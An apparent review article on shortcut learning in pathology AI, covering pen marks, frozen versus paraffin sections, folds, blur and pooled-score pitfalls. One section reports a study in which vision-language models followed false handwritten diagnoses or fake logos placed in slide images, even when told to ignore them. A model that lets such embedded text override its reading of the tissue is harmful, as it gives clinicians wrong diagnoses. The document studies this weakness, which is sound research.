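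Their model takes the tile features of CONCH, a pathology foundation model, and converts them with a sparse autoencoder. This network describes each tile by a few active "concepts" from a long list. A pathologist named each concept by looking at the ten tiles that activated it most strongly. The slide classifier computes a weighted sum of the concepts, so the researchers can calculate exactly how much each one added to a prediction.

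Five of the 74 concepts that were ever active corresponded to artifacts. Three of the ten concepts that contributed most to the PANDA predictions had no diagnostic content, and these represented blur and tissue borders, not ink. Sun and colleagues set the unwanted concepts to zero and retrained the model. Accuracy stayed at 91.6%, and the AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.964.

This is evidence against heavy use of ink on PANDA, but it is little evidence about occasional use, because the ranking averages each concept's contribution over the whole dataset. If an ink concept added 5 points to the tumour score on 2% of slides, its average contribution would be 0.1. It would rank below a concept that added 0.2 points to every slide, even though it might decide the outcome on every slide where it appeared.

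Ink shortcuts are also likely in cytology, the study of loose cells. In cervical screening, the person who first checks a slide often puts a dot on the glass beside suspicious cells so that a pathologist can find them, so dots should be more common on abnormal slides. Ink can also accompany a benign diagnosis. *Automated analysis of computerized morphological features of cell clusters associated with malignancy* used cells brushed from the bile duct and took its benign clusters from areas circled in pen. If the malignant clusters came from slides without circles, any ink that got into the images would have predicted a benign diagnosis. The study measured the shape and texture of the cells, so ink outside the clusters may not have mattered, but a network trained on whole tiles from such slides could have learned to use it.

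The nearest comparison outside pathology comes from dermoscopy, in which doctors photograph skin lesions through a magnifying lens, sometimes after marking the skin with surgical ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) examined how such markings relate to the performance of a melanoma recognition network, and Lucassen and colleagues cite that study when they warn that networks learn spurious correlations. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found ink in only 621 of the 25,331 images (2.5%) in ISIC 2019, a widely used public collection. The comparison is imperfect because doctors usually mark skin when a lesion looks suspicious, before anyone has examined the tissue, whereas pathologists often already know the diagnosis when they mark a slide. Ink on a slide could therefore be a more reliable cue, and a network could be more likely to learn it as a shortcut.

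### Models that can read the writing

The clearest demonstration that marks can override tissue comes from vision-language models, which accept images and text together and answer in words. They can work from a shrunken image of the whole slide in which handwriting is legible, so they can read notes that a tile-based classifier can't.

Clusmann and colleagues asked three such models to judge the T stage (how far the tumour had grown) of 14 colorectal cancers, count the cancerous lymph nodes in 13 samples from breast cancer patients, and decide whether 15 thyroid cancers had a mutation in the BRAF gene, in a RAS gene or in neither. They made three versions of each image, one without a label, one with the correct answer in computer-made handwriting and one with a wrong answer. They put the writing in the emptiest part of the picture. A wrong stage or node count was always at least two steps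 from the truth. Each model answered three times for each version, which gave 1,134 answers in all.

| Model | Stage, no label | Nodes, no label | Mutation, no label | All tasks, true label | All tasks, false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 31% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 36% | 93% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 23% | 38% | 84% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the thyroid cancers are the most telling. It was right 93% of the time without a label, so it could evidently get something useful from the tissue, but it was never right with a false label. Claude 3 Opus's 60% on the same task is less informative, because nine of the 15 tumours had a BRAF mutation and a model that always answered "BRAF" would have scored the same.

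The researchers had asked the models to flag any input that seemed suspicious or contradictory. False labels led to significantly more flags only in the thyroid task.

Following a handwritten label can be reasonable because, as Clusmann and colleagues acknowledge, the label probably comes from a pathologist and is more often right than wrong. They therefore tested a hint that nobody would mistake for a diagnosis, the logo of an invented "National Ovarian Cancer Center" or "National Prostate Cancer Center" in the corner of the image. The models had to choose the organ from five options for 15 ovarian and 15 prostate cancers. Without a logo, Claude 3 Opus was right 30% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43% and GPT-4o 18%, compared with 20% for guessing. The matching logo raised their accuracy to 90%, 90% and 100%, and the wrong logo lowered it to 9%, 7% and 0%.

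Some of this is unsurprising, because a model that can barely identify the organ loses little by relying on the logo. But both Claude models correctly identified 58% of the prostate cancers without any logo. With the wrong logo, they could have identified at most 18%, even if all their correct answers were for prostate slides.

Telling the models to ignore the hints didn't help. The researchers repeated every test with an added instruction to "focus exclusively on the tissue" and a warning that labels and watermarks could mislead. With false hints, accuracy rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but neither change was significant. GPT-4o stayed at 0%. With true hints, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100%, though it should have fallen if the instruction had made the model disregard the hints.

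These results are based on 72 cases, since the 3,888 answers in the full study include many repeats. The effects are so large that the small sample hardly matters. How far they apply to real ink is less certain, because every label in the experiment was legible, stood on a white background and addressed the exact question the model was asked, while many real notes are case numbers.

*NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *Incidental Prompt Injections on Vision-Language Models in Real-Life Histopathology*. A prompt injection is text in a model's input that changes its answer in a way the user did not intend. *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, an announcement by EKFZ for Digital Health, one of the institutes involved, describes models trained specifically on pathology as "presumably less prone" to such errors, but the study tested only general commercial models.

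Those models date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer ones. *OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested ten models, but on brain scans with inserted radiology reports, including some text too faint for people to see. Inserting text this way is closer to a deliberate attack than to a pathologist's note.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested SlideChat, a pathology-trained assistant that answers questions about whole slides, on 1,227 multiple-choice questions about TCGA cases. It got 74.82% right with the slide and 74.41% without it. The general language model inside SlideChat got only 43.52% without a slide, so SlideChat had apparently learned in training how to guess the answers from the questions. Another assistant, WSI-LLaVA, did a few percentage points worse without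 the slide. Zhang and colleagues did not add written labels to the slides, but an assistant like SlideChat might well resist a false label, only because it hardly uses the slide.

The vision-language results are not evidence about ordinary slide classifiers, which can respond differently to the same pen mark. If someone has written "benign" in blue ink beside the tissue, a vision-language model that relies on the note will answer "benign". A classifier trained on slides where blue ink usually meant a tumour will lean towards "tumour", because it responds to the colour and can't interpret the text.

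The classifier has to learn the association between ink and diagnosis from its training slides, so a developer can prevent it by making ink equally common in both classes. A vision-language model has already learned to read from general text and images, so the first inked slide it receives can mislead it. Covering or erasing the ink before the image reaches the model should help in both cases.

### Scanning first, marking later

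In a fully digital laboratory, a technician scans the slide before the pathologist examines it, and the pathologist marks the digital image instead of the glass. A classifier used there would rarely receive an inked slide, which is a reason to regard ink as a problem for research archives rather than medical practice.

The German survey found pen marks on 18.1% of slides from recent cases, so pens were still in use. Clusmann and colleagues describe pathology as still in transition from glass slides to digital images. But they don't report whether the laboratories scanned those slides before or after marking them, so the survey can't show how many inked slides would reach a classifier in daily work. Some probably would, because a slide sent from another hospital for a second opinion may arrive with marks on it, and a slide taken out of storage for scanning may also have them.

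Even where the objection is right about the clinic, a model can still be unsafe. Developers train largely on archived slides, which pathologists may already have marked. A model that learns to rely on the ink will miss more tumours on freshly scanned, unmarked slides, as the mixed model did in the invented example. Its developers could discover this in advance by testing on slides without ink, such as PANDA's, but not by testing on a held-out part of the marked archive.

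## Frozen and paraffin sections in public archives

Freezing or paraffin embedding permanently changes every cell in a section, unlike a pen mark, which covers part of a slide and can be wiped off. Almost any tile therefore contains some trace of the preparation. In TCGA, this trace is also linked to the diagnosis, because nearly all the slides of normal tissue are frozen sections, while the tumour slides are a mixture of frozen and paraffin sections.

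### What freezing and formalin do to cells

Soft tissue is mostly water. When a technician freezes a fresh piece, the water forms crystals that push the solid contents aside, and slower freezing makes larger crystals. After the section thaws on the glass, the crystals leave holes between and inside cells. Nuclei often look swollen, and their chromatin (the packed DNA, whose pattern helps pathologists recognise malignant cells) looks smudged.

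Ozyoruk, Can and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Frozen Section to FFPE Translation*, add that frozen sections fold and tear easily, dry out, and stain unevenly because their thickness varies. They warn that this damage can hide malignant cells and make benign ones look atypical. Some organs are affected more than others. In the lung, the air sacs can collapse, and a pathologist may then miss the earliest form of adenocarcinoma. In the brain, the damage makes it harder to tell a low-grade tumour from gliosis, a benign reaction of the tissue.

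Formalin links proteins together, which holds the parts of the cell in place during embedding. The cells shrink a little, but the nuclei keep sharp edges and a clear chromatin pattern. Paraffin sections also have artifacts, such as the perinuclear halo, and they take much longer to make. Ozyoruk and colleagues give 12 to 48 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for a frozen section.

Frozen and paraffin sections can also differ in thickness. In *Frozen-to-Paraffin*, a study of thyroid cancer, Gadermayr, Tschuchnig and colleagues (2020) used 5-micrometre frozen sections and 2-micrometre paraffin sections from the same hospital. A network that separates the two preparations could therefore be using holes, smudged nuclei, thickness or colour, and high accuracy alone doesn't show which.

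### Why TCGA's normal tissue is frozen

TCGA has frozen sections mainly because it needed to measure DNA and RNA, which freezing preserves better than formalin does. Laboratories cut thin sections from the top and bottom of a frozen piece of tissue and used the material in between for the molecular measurements. Pathologists used the scanned sections to check that the piece contained enough tumour.

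Each slide's name records this arrangement. TS, MS and BS stand for top, middle and bottom slides, which are all frozen sections. DX marks a diagnostic slide, a paraffin section that the hospital made to diagnose the patient, usually from another piece of the tumour. A separate number gives the sample type. *Aggregation of cohorts for histopathological diagnosis with deep morphological analysis* lists 01 for a primary tumour and 11 for normal tissue.

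In *Pan-cancer diagnostic consensus*, 60% of the roughly 29,000 TCGA slides with a recorded preparation were frozen. Noorbakhsh, Farahmand and colleagues (2020) worked with a similar number of slides in *Deep learning-based cross-classifications reveal conserved spatial behaviors within tumor histological images* and report that the archive has "very few normal FFPE" images. In the 19 cancer types they used to tell tumour from normal tissue, 24% of the frozen slides were normal. They chose only types with at least 25 normal samples, so the share of frozen slides that are normal is probably lower across the whole archive.

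The imbalance makes sense given what TCGA was for. The project needed normal tissue for molecular comparison, so it collected that tissue frozen, whereas a diagnostic slide exists because a patient has a tumour. ("Normal" here means tissue from beside the tumour. Noorbakhsh and colleagues think "non-tumor" would be a better word for it.)

A researcher who wants to train a tumour detector on whole-slide labels therefore has few good options. Noorbakhsh and colleagues used frozen slides for both classes. *Aggregation of cohorts for histopathological diagnosis with deep morphological analysis* did the same, even though it describes paraffin images as higher quality.

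Researchers who don't need normal slides can keep only paraffin slides. *Single patch super-resolution of histopathology whole slide images* excludes frozen scans on the grounds that they and the diagnostic slides belong to different domains for machine vision. Idlahcen, Himmi and Mahmoudi (2020), in *CNN-Based Approach for Cervical Cancer Classification in Whole-Slide Histopathology Images*, used the slide names to pick out ten paraffin slides of two cervical cancers.

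Section type can become a shortcut when researchers use every available slide, or when they choose paraffin sections of tumours for their quality and take normal tissue from wherever they can find it.

### A pooled score in an invented archive

Suppose a researcher pools 400 frozen tumour slides, 100 frozen normal slides and 500 paraffin tumour slides. These numbers are invented, but the pool, like TCGA, has no normal paraffin slides.

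A model that responds only to the preparation could give every paraffin slide a score of 1 and every frozen slide a score of 0, whatever the tissue looks like. With 900 tumour slides and 100 normal ones, there are 90,000 tumour-normal pairs. In 50,000 of them, the tumour slide is paraffin and the normal slide is frozen, so the tumour slide scores higher. In the other 40,000, both slides are frozen and tie, and each tie counts as half a win. The AUC is therefore (50,000 + 20,000) / 90,000, or 0.78.

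Among the frozen slides, every tumour-normal pair ties, so the AUC is 0.5. An AUC can't be calculated for the paraffin slides alone because none of them are normal. The 0.78 comes entirely from comparing paraffin tumour slides with frozen normal slides.

In this archive, the pooled AUC is always a weighted average:

pooled AUC = 4/9 × (AUC of frozen tumours against frozen normals) + 5/9 × (AUC of paraffin tumours against frozen normals)

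A model can score well on the second term just by recognising paraffin. If it does so perfectly and classifies frozen slides with an AUC of 0.90, its pooled AUC is 0.96. Reporting only the pooled figure would overstate how well the model recognises tumours. If every tumour slide were paraffin and every normal slide frozen, the first term would vanish, and a model could reach an AUC of 1.0 without detecting any feature of cancer.

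The remedy at the scoring stage is to stratify, which means calculating a separate AUC for each preparation. This takes little work, since the slide names already give the preparation. But a model can have high stratified AUCs and still give many false alarms in one preparation. Suppose the model with an AUC of 0.90 on frozen slides ranks paraffin slides equally well, but adds a large constant to the score of every paraffin slide. The constant doesn't change the order of slides within a preparation, so both stratified AUCs are 0.90. Yet if the developer sets the cut-off between tumour and normal using the frozen slides, the constant can raise every normal paraffin slide above it. A developer should therefore also count the false alarms in each preparation at the cut-off the model will use.

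For that count, the developer needs normal paraffin slides from another source. Benign paraffin slides are a large part of routine work in any pathology department. A model that had learned to treat paraffin as a sign of tumour would raise a false alarm on all of them, and during operations it would tend to classify frozen sections of tumour as normal.

### Reading the preparation from the image

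A network can use the shortcut only if it can recognise how a slide was prepared. Several groups have trained networks to do this because laboratories and archives sometimes mislabel slides, and software could find the mistakes.

*Multimodal Multitask Representation Learning for Pathology Biobank Metadata Prediction* (Weng, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes a network for filling in missing records in tissue collections. The team trained it on 18,413 slides from a teaching hospital to predict how each slide was prepared, its tissue type and stain, and whether the sample came from a biopsy or an operation. The input could include a small image of the whole slide, three magnified tiles, the text of the pathology report and some facts about the case. They also tested the network on 10,440 TCGA slides that pathologists had labelled.

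Thaeter and colleagues, who use this work as their benchmark, report that it predicted the preparation with an AUC of 0.78 from the small image alone, 0.84 for the best version without magnified tiles, and 0.91 with everything included. The 0.78 is the cleanest measure of how much a small image reveals, because pathology reports may mention frozen sections and the text may have raised the scores of the versions that used it.

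Frozen and paraffin sections are much easier to tell apart with full-resolution tiles. Thaeter and colleagues cite a 2022 conference poster by Dan and colleagues, in which a network classified thousands of tiles per slide at 40-fold magnification. A majority vote across the tiles identified the preparation with 98.91% accuracy. This result is more relevant to diagnostic models than the results from small images, because most slide classifiers also use magnified tiles.

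Thaeter and colleagues worked with thumbnails, the small previews that a scanner typically takes before the full scan. Thumbnails don't resolve single cells, so they can't show ice holes in a nucleus. The model divides each thumbnail into 32 tiles, passes each tile through UNI and averages the predictions. They trained it on 1,200 slides from Munich, half frozen and half paraffin, and tested it on slides from four sources.

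| Test slides | Scanner | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Leica GT 450 DX | 89% | 0.94 |
| TCGA | Leica AT2 | 81% | 0.88 |
| Augsburg | Philips UFS | 56% | 0.72 |
| Regensburg | 3DHISTECH P1000 | 50% | 0.72 |

The drop in the last two rows suggests that the model relied partly on colour or other properties of Leica images. Thaeter and colleagues attribute the drop to the scanners. This is plausible, but each hospital also prepared its own slides, so the comparison can't separate the effects of scanning from those of slide preparation.

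The Regensburg row is an example of the cut-off problem. An AUC of 0.72 means the model ranked the slides better than chance, but its accuracy was no better than a coin toss. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.66. Labeling every slide positive would give 0.67 on these 202 evenly divided slides, so the model must have labeled nearly all of them positive.

Preparation is therefore clearly decodable, most easily at the magnification diagnostic models use. Decodability doesn't show that a tumour classifier uses preparation, just as it doesn't for the scanner and institute in Schmitt and colleagues' experiments.

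### Moving a classifier from one preparation to the other

Jang, Song and Lee (2021), in *Generalizability of Deep Learning System for the Pathologic Diagnosis of Various Cancers*, measured how well tumour classifiers work on the type of preparation they weren't trained on. They trained 12 networks on TCGA slides, one on frozen sections and one on paraffin sections for each of six cancers, and kept a tenth of the patients for testing. Each network labelled small tiles as tumour or normal. A separate network had already discarded tiles with bubbles, blur, pen marks or folds.

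When the training and test slides had the same preparation, the AUC for tiles ranged from 0.982 to 0.999. The table gives all the results, rounded to two decimal places.

| Cancer | Frozen slides, frozen-trained | Frozen slides, paraffin-trained | Paraffin slides, paraffin-trained | Paraffin slides, frozen-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Lung | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
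| Colorectal | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Stomach | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Bile duct | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Liver | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

The last column shows that what the networks learned about tumours in one preparation transferred badly to the other, but it doesn't prove that they used a shortcut. Each network trained on tumour and normal tiles from a single preparation, either frozen or paraffin, so the preparation couldn't help it tell the two apart. Swollen nuclei and ice holes could cause the poor transfer without any false cue in the training data.

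Differences in labelling may also explain some of the drop. TCGA's frozen slides consist almost entirely of either tumour or normal tissue, so Jang and colleagues gave every tile the label of its slide. The paraffin slides contain both, and two of the researchers outlined the tumour and normal regions by hand. A network trained on frozen slides therefore learned to label everything on a tumour slide as tumour, including any connective tissue between the cancer cells. On a paraffin slide, similar tissue may lie outside the outlined tumour, where that label would count as a mistake. This explanation fits the results for bladder, colorectal and bile duct cancer, where networks trained on frozen slides lost far more performance on paraffin slides than paraffin-trained networks lost on frozen slides. The results for lung, stomach and liver cancer don't show this pattern.

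The frozen-trained networks might also have used another kind of shortcut. Their tumour and normal tiles came from different slides, so the networks could have separated them by any trait that differed between the tumour and normal slides. The drop in performance on paraffin slides can't show whether they did.

Jang and colleagues also applied the paraffin-trained stomach and colorectal networks to paraffin slides from a hospital in Seoul, scanned on a Philips machine, and got AUCs of 0.991 and 0.993. Changing the hospital, country and scanner had almost no effect on performance, whereas on frozen slides from TCGA the same networks' AUCs fell to 0.90 and 0.94. But in the frozen test the labelling changed along with the preparation, while in the Seoul test it stayed the same because the same two researchers had drawn the regions.

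The bile duct figure of 0.48 deserves the least weight because that collection is one of the smallest in TCGA, and a tenth of its patients can be only a few people. Jang and colleagues also trained at least five models for each dataset and reported the "most appropriate" ones, which could inflate the matched scores if the test results influenced the choice.

Gadermayr and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish two kinds of thyroid cancer, and avoided the problem of transfer by training and testing on the same preparation each time. They had 40 frozen and 40 paraffin slides of similar tissue from the same patients. Paraffin gave the best accuracy in 32 of the 36 configurations that the paper counts. Both cancers appeared in equal numbers in both preparations, so freezing could act only as a nuisance artifact, and it evidently lowered accuracy. Each test set had only about eight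 slides, though, so the consistency across configurations matters more than the size of any one difference.

Freezing damage can also lead a classifier to mistake normal tissue for tumour. In Noorbakhsh and colleagues' frozen-only experiment, the average AUC for slides was 0.995, and most of the mistakes were normal slides in which the network labelled too many tiles as tumour. Their pathology review found that such slides often had folds, poor quality or heavy damage from freezing. This agrees with Ozyoruk and colleagues' warning that freezing can make benign cells look atypical.

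### Studies that put both preparations in one training set

Noorbakhsh and colleagues did pool frozen and paraffin slides for another task, distinguishing cancer subtypes in ten tissues. The risk of a shortcut is smaller there because the task uses no normal slides, and a patient's frozen and paraffin slides get the same subtype label. The researchers also scored the two preparations separately. Accuracy was comparable, though generally somewhat better on paraffin slides, especially for brain tumours and sarcomas, and tissues that were hard to classify in one preparation tended to be hard in the other. If the networks had relied on the preparation to predict the subtype, the separate scores should have been much worse than the pooled ones.

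Pooling frozen and paraffin slides is riskier when the task is to recognise the cancer type. Noorbakhsh and colleagues report an average paraffin-to-frozen slide ratio of 1.0 across the ten tissues, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A cancer one standard deviation below that average would have a ratio of 0.5, so a third of its slides would be paraffin, while a cancer one standard deviation above would have a ratio of 1.5, or 60% paraffin. The preparation alone would separate the slides of these two cancers with an AUC of 0.63.

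Molecular labels, such as mutations, also belong to the patient, so pooling ought to be fairly safe for them as well. It could still go wrong if the patients with only one kind of slide differed from the rest, for example because they came from different hospitals. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Modelling Histology and Molecular Markers for Cancer Classification*, trained a model on frozen and paraffin slides of gliomas and reported its scores both ways. The model had five tasks. The table covers the three that predict genetic changes used to classify these tumours, and the diagnosis itself. (The fifth was to detect dead tissue and the overgrowth of small blood vessels.)

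| Task | AUC, pooled | AUC, paraffin | AUC, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.931 |
| 1p/19q loss | 0.909 | 0.922 | 0.834 |
| CDKN2A/B loss | 0.760 | 0.828 | 0.666 |
| Diagnosis | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.892 |

If the classifier were relying on the type of preparation, a pooled score would be higher than both separate scores, and none here is. But pooling hides weaker performance on frozen slides. Wang and colleagues call the frozen results "slightly inferior, yet still comparable", which fits the IDH row but not the task whose AUC falls from 0.828 to 0.666. Even for the diagnosis, where the AUCs are close, accuracy was 82.1% on paraffin slides and 75.2% on frozen slides.

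A general loss of detail in frozen sections may be enough to explain the drops in performance for both 1p/19q loss and CDKN2A/B. Frozen sections also lack the halo that often marks oligodendroglioma in paraffin. Because 1p/19q loss defines that tumour, the missing halo could contribute to the first drop, but it can't explain the bigger one for CDKN2A/B. One might even have expected classifiers to do better on TCGA's frozen slides, since these were cut right beside the tissue that supplied the DNA.

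Other studies pool the preparations in very unequal amounts. *Teacher-student collaborated multiple instance learning for pan-cancer PDL1 expression prediction* predicts the activity of a gene that matters for immunotherapy, and its data include 8,719 frozen slides and 2,966 paraffin slides. A pooled score therefore mostly measures performance on frozen slides, although a hospital would more often want the prediction for a paraffin slide.

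It is hard to find a published demonstration that a tumour detector trained on TCGA took the preparation shortcut, partly because careful groups avoid the mixture of frozen and paraffin slides that would allow it. One possible case is *Exploring Histological Similarities Across Cancers From a Deep Learning Perspective*, in which Menon, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained networks to separate cancer from normal tissue in seven organs, giving each tile the label of its slide. They report using 9,792 slides, all paraffin, which is difficult to reconcile with Noorbakhsh and colleagues' finding that TCGA has hardly any normal paraffin slides. If the normal slides were frozen and the cancer slides paraffin, the networks could have scored well without learning anything about cancer.

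Such a shortcut would also work in every organ, since ice damage looks much the same in all of them. Menon and colleagues report that all their models did well on liver, whereas Jang and colleagues, who used hand-drawn regions on paraffin slides, found that liver classifiers and those for other cancers generally did poorly on each other's slides. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this contrast only raises the suspicion that Menon's models used the shortcut, which the slide names would confirm or rule out.

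### Turning frozen images into paraffin-style images

Some researchers keep frozen slides and try to correct the images with software that redraws them as if the tissue had been fixed in formalin and embedded in paraffin. They usually use a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, converts frozen tiles and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the converted tiles from real paraffin ones. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator often misclassifies the converted tiles.

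Nobody can freeze a piece of tissue and also embed the same piece fresh in paraffin, so the generator learns from separate collections of frozen and paraffin tiles rather than matched pairs. Without further constraints, it could produce a convincing image of different tissue. To prevent this, Ozyoruk and colleagues penalise it for changing pixels too much and for losing the match between each small region before and after conversion.

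AI-FFPE takes two to four minutes to convert each frozen slide. CLAM, an existing slide classifier trained on paraffin sections, distinguished two types of lung cancer with an AUC of 0.906 on unconverted frozen slides and 0.952 on converted ones. Conversion also raised its AUC for separating low-grade gliomas from glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, from 0.912 to 0.984. Gadermayr and colleagues also found that conversion improved the classification of frozen thyroid slides in every configuration they tried.

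These gains are large enough to be useful, but they don't show that the repaired detail is correct. Conversion also makes colour and contrast more uniform, and that alone can help a classifier. Gadermayr and colleagues suspect this effect because the converted frozen slides did better than real paraffin slides in one of their settings.

Ozyoruk and colleagues also showed 20 pathologists a mix of real and converted tiles. The pathologists judged 56% of the converted lung tiles to be real, but only 43.8% of the real ones. The converted tiles therefore look convincing, but this result doesn't show that they are faithful to the patient's tissue, which matters more for diagnosis.

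In the paper's experiments, a version of the generator without the penalty on changed pixels added red blood cells, which could falsely suggest bleeding. A version without the attention block, which helps the generator locate artifacts, filled the hollow centres of blood vessels with connective tissue. Ozyoruk and colleagues write that the final system doesn't seem to introduce misleading structures, but it still fills the holes left by ice, and the frozen image contains no record of what was there before. The filling is a guess based on what usually surrounds such gaps, and it is harder for a pathologist to recognise as a guess when it looks realistic.

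A strong pixel penalty makes the generator leave the freezing damage in place, but a weak one makes it easier for the generator to add features that were not in the original image.

Falahkheirkhah, Guo and colleagues use a different safeguard on kidney slides in *A generative adversarial approach to facilitate archival-quality histopathologic diagnoses from frozen tissue* (2021). One generator converts a frozen-section image to paraffin style, a second converts it back, and training penalises any difference from the original. This discourages the first generator from discarding information, but it protects less well against invented detail, because the second generator can learn to delete whatever the first one added.

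Five pathologists judged 35 frozen, 35 converted and 35 real paraffin images, and their agreement with one another was measured using kappa.

| Question | Frozen | Converted | Real paraffin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or cancerous? | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Which grade of cancer? | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Conversion closed less than half of the gap on the more important question, whether the tissue is cancerous. Falahkheirkhah and colleagues report that damage from freezing and folding persisted in the converted images. Agreement is also not the same as accuracy, because five pathologists who look at the same invented nucleus may all make the same mistake. (Three of the five also appear to be authors of the paper, although they judged the images blind.)

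Conversion is an especially poor answer to the shortcut in TCGA. If a researcher converted the frozen normal slides and trained a classifier to separate them from real paraffin tumours, only the normal images would have passed through a generator. The classifier could learn to recognise the generator's traces, or the remaining freezing damage, instead of the original preparation. This could happen even though pathologists can't tell converted tiles from real ones, because a network can respond to patterns too faint for people to see.

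The generator's training could make matters worse. TCGA's paraffin slides nearly all come from tumours, while a sizeable minority of its frozen slides are normal. If a researcher trains a generator on both collections without filtering them, the discriminator can reject a converted normal tile simply because it contains no tumour, which would push the generator to add features of cancer to healthy tissue. Using only tumour slides would avoid that pressure, but the generator would then be untrained on the normal slides it was meant to convert.

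## Folds, bubbles, section thickness and blur

Two paraffin sections from the same block can differ in thickness, in how flat they lie on the glass and in how sharp their scans are. A TCGA slide's name shows whether the section is frozen or paraffin, but not whether it has folds or the scan is out of focus. Laboratories often don't record thickness either, and Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* that many workflows don't require them to.

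### How thickness changes brightness and colour

Each micrometre of evenly stained tissue absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it. The Beer–Lambert law describes this with a quantity called absorbance:

absorbance = log₁₀(light entering / light leaving)

Absorbance is proportional to dye concentration and tissue thickness. If a section passes 50% of the light, a second layer passes 50% of what is left, so tissue that overlaps once passes 25%. Some folds are pleats, in which the section doubles back and then forward again, creating three layers that pass 12.5%.

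The same rule applies to flat sections of different thicknesses. If a 3-micrometre section passes 50% of the light, a 5-micrometre section with the same concentration of dye passes 0.5^(5/3), or about 32%, and a 2-micrometre section passes 0.5^(2/3), or about 63%. Shah and colleagues note that each laboratory chooses its own thickness, and a 2-micrometre section would pass twice as much light as a 5-micrometre one.

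A fold also changes the tissue's colour, because the dyes absorb some colours more than others. Suppose a patch of pink tissue passes 80% of red light, 40% of green and 70% of blue. Two layers pass 64%, 16% and 49%. Saturation, here the gap between the strongest and weakest colour as a share of the strongest, rises from 50% to 75%. A fold is therefore darker and more strongly coloured than the tissue around it. Bautista and Yagi (2010), in *Improving the visualization and detection of tissue folds in whole slide images*, used the difference between saturation and brightness to make folds stand out, though dark nuclei sometimes caused errors.

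### Why thick and uneven tissue blurs

A lens's depth of field is the thickness of the layer it holds in focus. The review *Computational pathology for musculoskeletal conditions using machine learning* gives a depth of field of 1 micrometre for a typical 40× objective, so about four-fifths of the depth of a 5-micrometre section is out of focus at any moment.

*Whole-Slide Image Focus Quality* (Kohlberger, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason that blur affecting single cells is common even in ordinary scans. A scanner could photograph the section at several depths, but that takes too long and makes the files too large for routine work.

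Blur can also cover much larger areas. The scanner may focus on a speck of debris on the coverslip and blur the entire slide, or lose focus along one strip and leave a blurred lane with straight edges. Folds can also cause blur, because scanners often choose focus points from a quick preliminary image in which a fold looks like any other tissue. If a focus point lands on the fold, the flat tissue beside it can be blurred.

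A bubble shifts the focus because air bends light less than the mounting medium that normally fills the space under the coverslip. Tissue beneath 20 micrometres of a medium with a refractive index of 1.5 appears about 13 micrometres down (20 / 1.5), compared with the full 20 micrometres if the space is filled with air. This 7-micrometre difference is several times the depth of field, so the tissue under the bubble blurs unless the scanner refocuses there.

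Cutting thinner sections can improve scans. *A relationship between slide quality and image quality in whole slide imaging* compared sections of human breast and mouse tissue, cut at 2 to 9 micrometres and scanned on six devices. The 3-micrometre sections needed significantly fewer focus points than the 7-micrometre sections and took 10–15% less time to scan. Experienced pathologists also judged the thinner sections to have better images, with clearer nucleoli (small dense bodies inside the nucleus).

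### How these artifacts could come to predict a diagnosis

Section thickness probably depends mostly on the laboratory. Shah and colleagues attribute its variation to the technician's skill, the blade, and the design, calibration and wear of the microtome, and also mention the consistency of the tissue. A firm tumour and the soft tissue around it might cut differently, which would link thickness to the diagnosis even within one laboratory.

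Thickness can also depend on the method of preparation. In Gadermayr and colleagues' thyroid study, the frozen sections were thicker than the paraffin ones. If the hospitals that supplied TCGA also cut frozen sections thicker, the sections on its normal slides, which are nearly all frozen, would be thicker on average than those on its tumour slides.

Blur depends on both the scanner and the tissue. Kohlberger and colleagues name fat as especially prone to it. Normal breast contains a lot of fat, so blurred tiles from breast slides could be normal more often than sharp ones. If 20% of normal tiles and 5% of tumour tiles were blurred, the rule "blurred means normal" would have an AUC of 0.575, a weak cue that a network might still pick up.

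Folds probably depend partly on section size, since a large slice of a surgical specimen has more room to crease than a thin needle biopsy. If a researcher took tumour slides from operations and benign slides from biopsies, folds could predict cancer in that dataset. Bubbles are more likely linked to how a laboratory mounts coverslips than to a diagnosis.

These routes are plausible, but measuring the strength of the associations would require counts of each artifact by diagnosis and by hospital. Kohlberger and colleagues describe where blur tends to occur, but don't compare its frequency in tumour and normal tissue. Koparir, Tarakci Gencer and Sengur (2026), in *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides*, cite an estimate that folds affect more than 40% of cases, but the figure isn't broken down by diagnosis.

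Measurements by institution are more extensive, but they combine all the differences between hospitals. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models and found that the features of all ten strongly reflected the medical centre. Their robustness index is above one when biological features influence a model's representation of an image more than the centre's signature does. Only one model scored above one, and only slightly.

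When classifiers that used these features got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of other cancer types from the same centre. This is stronger evidence than decodability alone, because it links the centre's signature to actual errors. But staining is part of that signature, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effects of thickness, folds or focus.

Newer models still have this problem. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) lists tissue preparation, sectioning, staining and scanning as sources of the non-biological differences that such models encode. It compared 20 tile-level models on three benchmarks and found similar rankings on each, with a correlation of about 0.90. The choice of foundation model could therefore meaningfully affect robustness.

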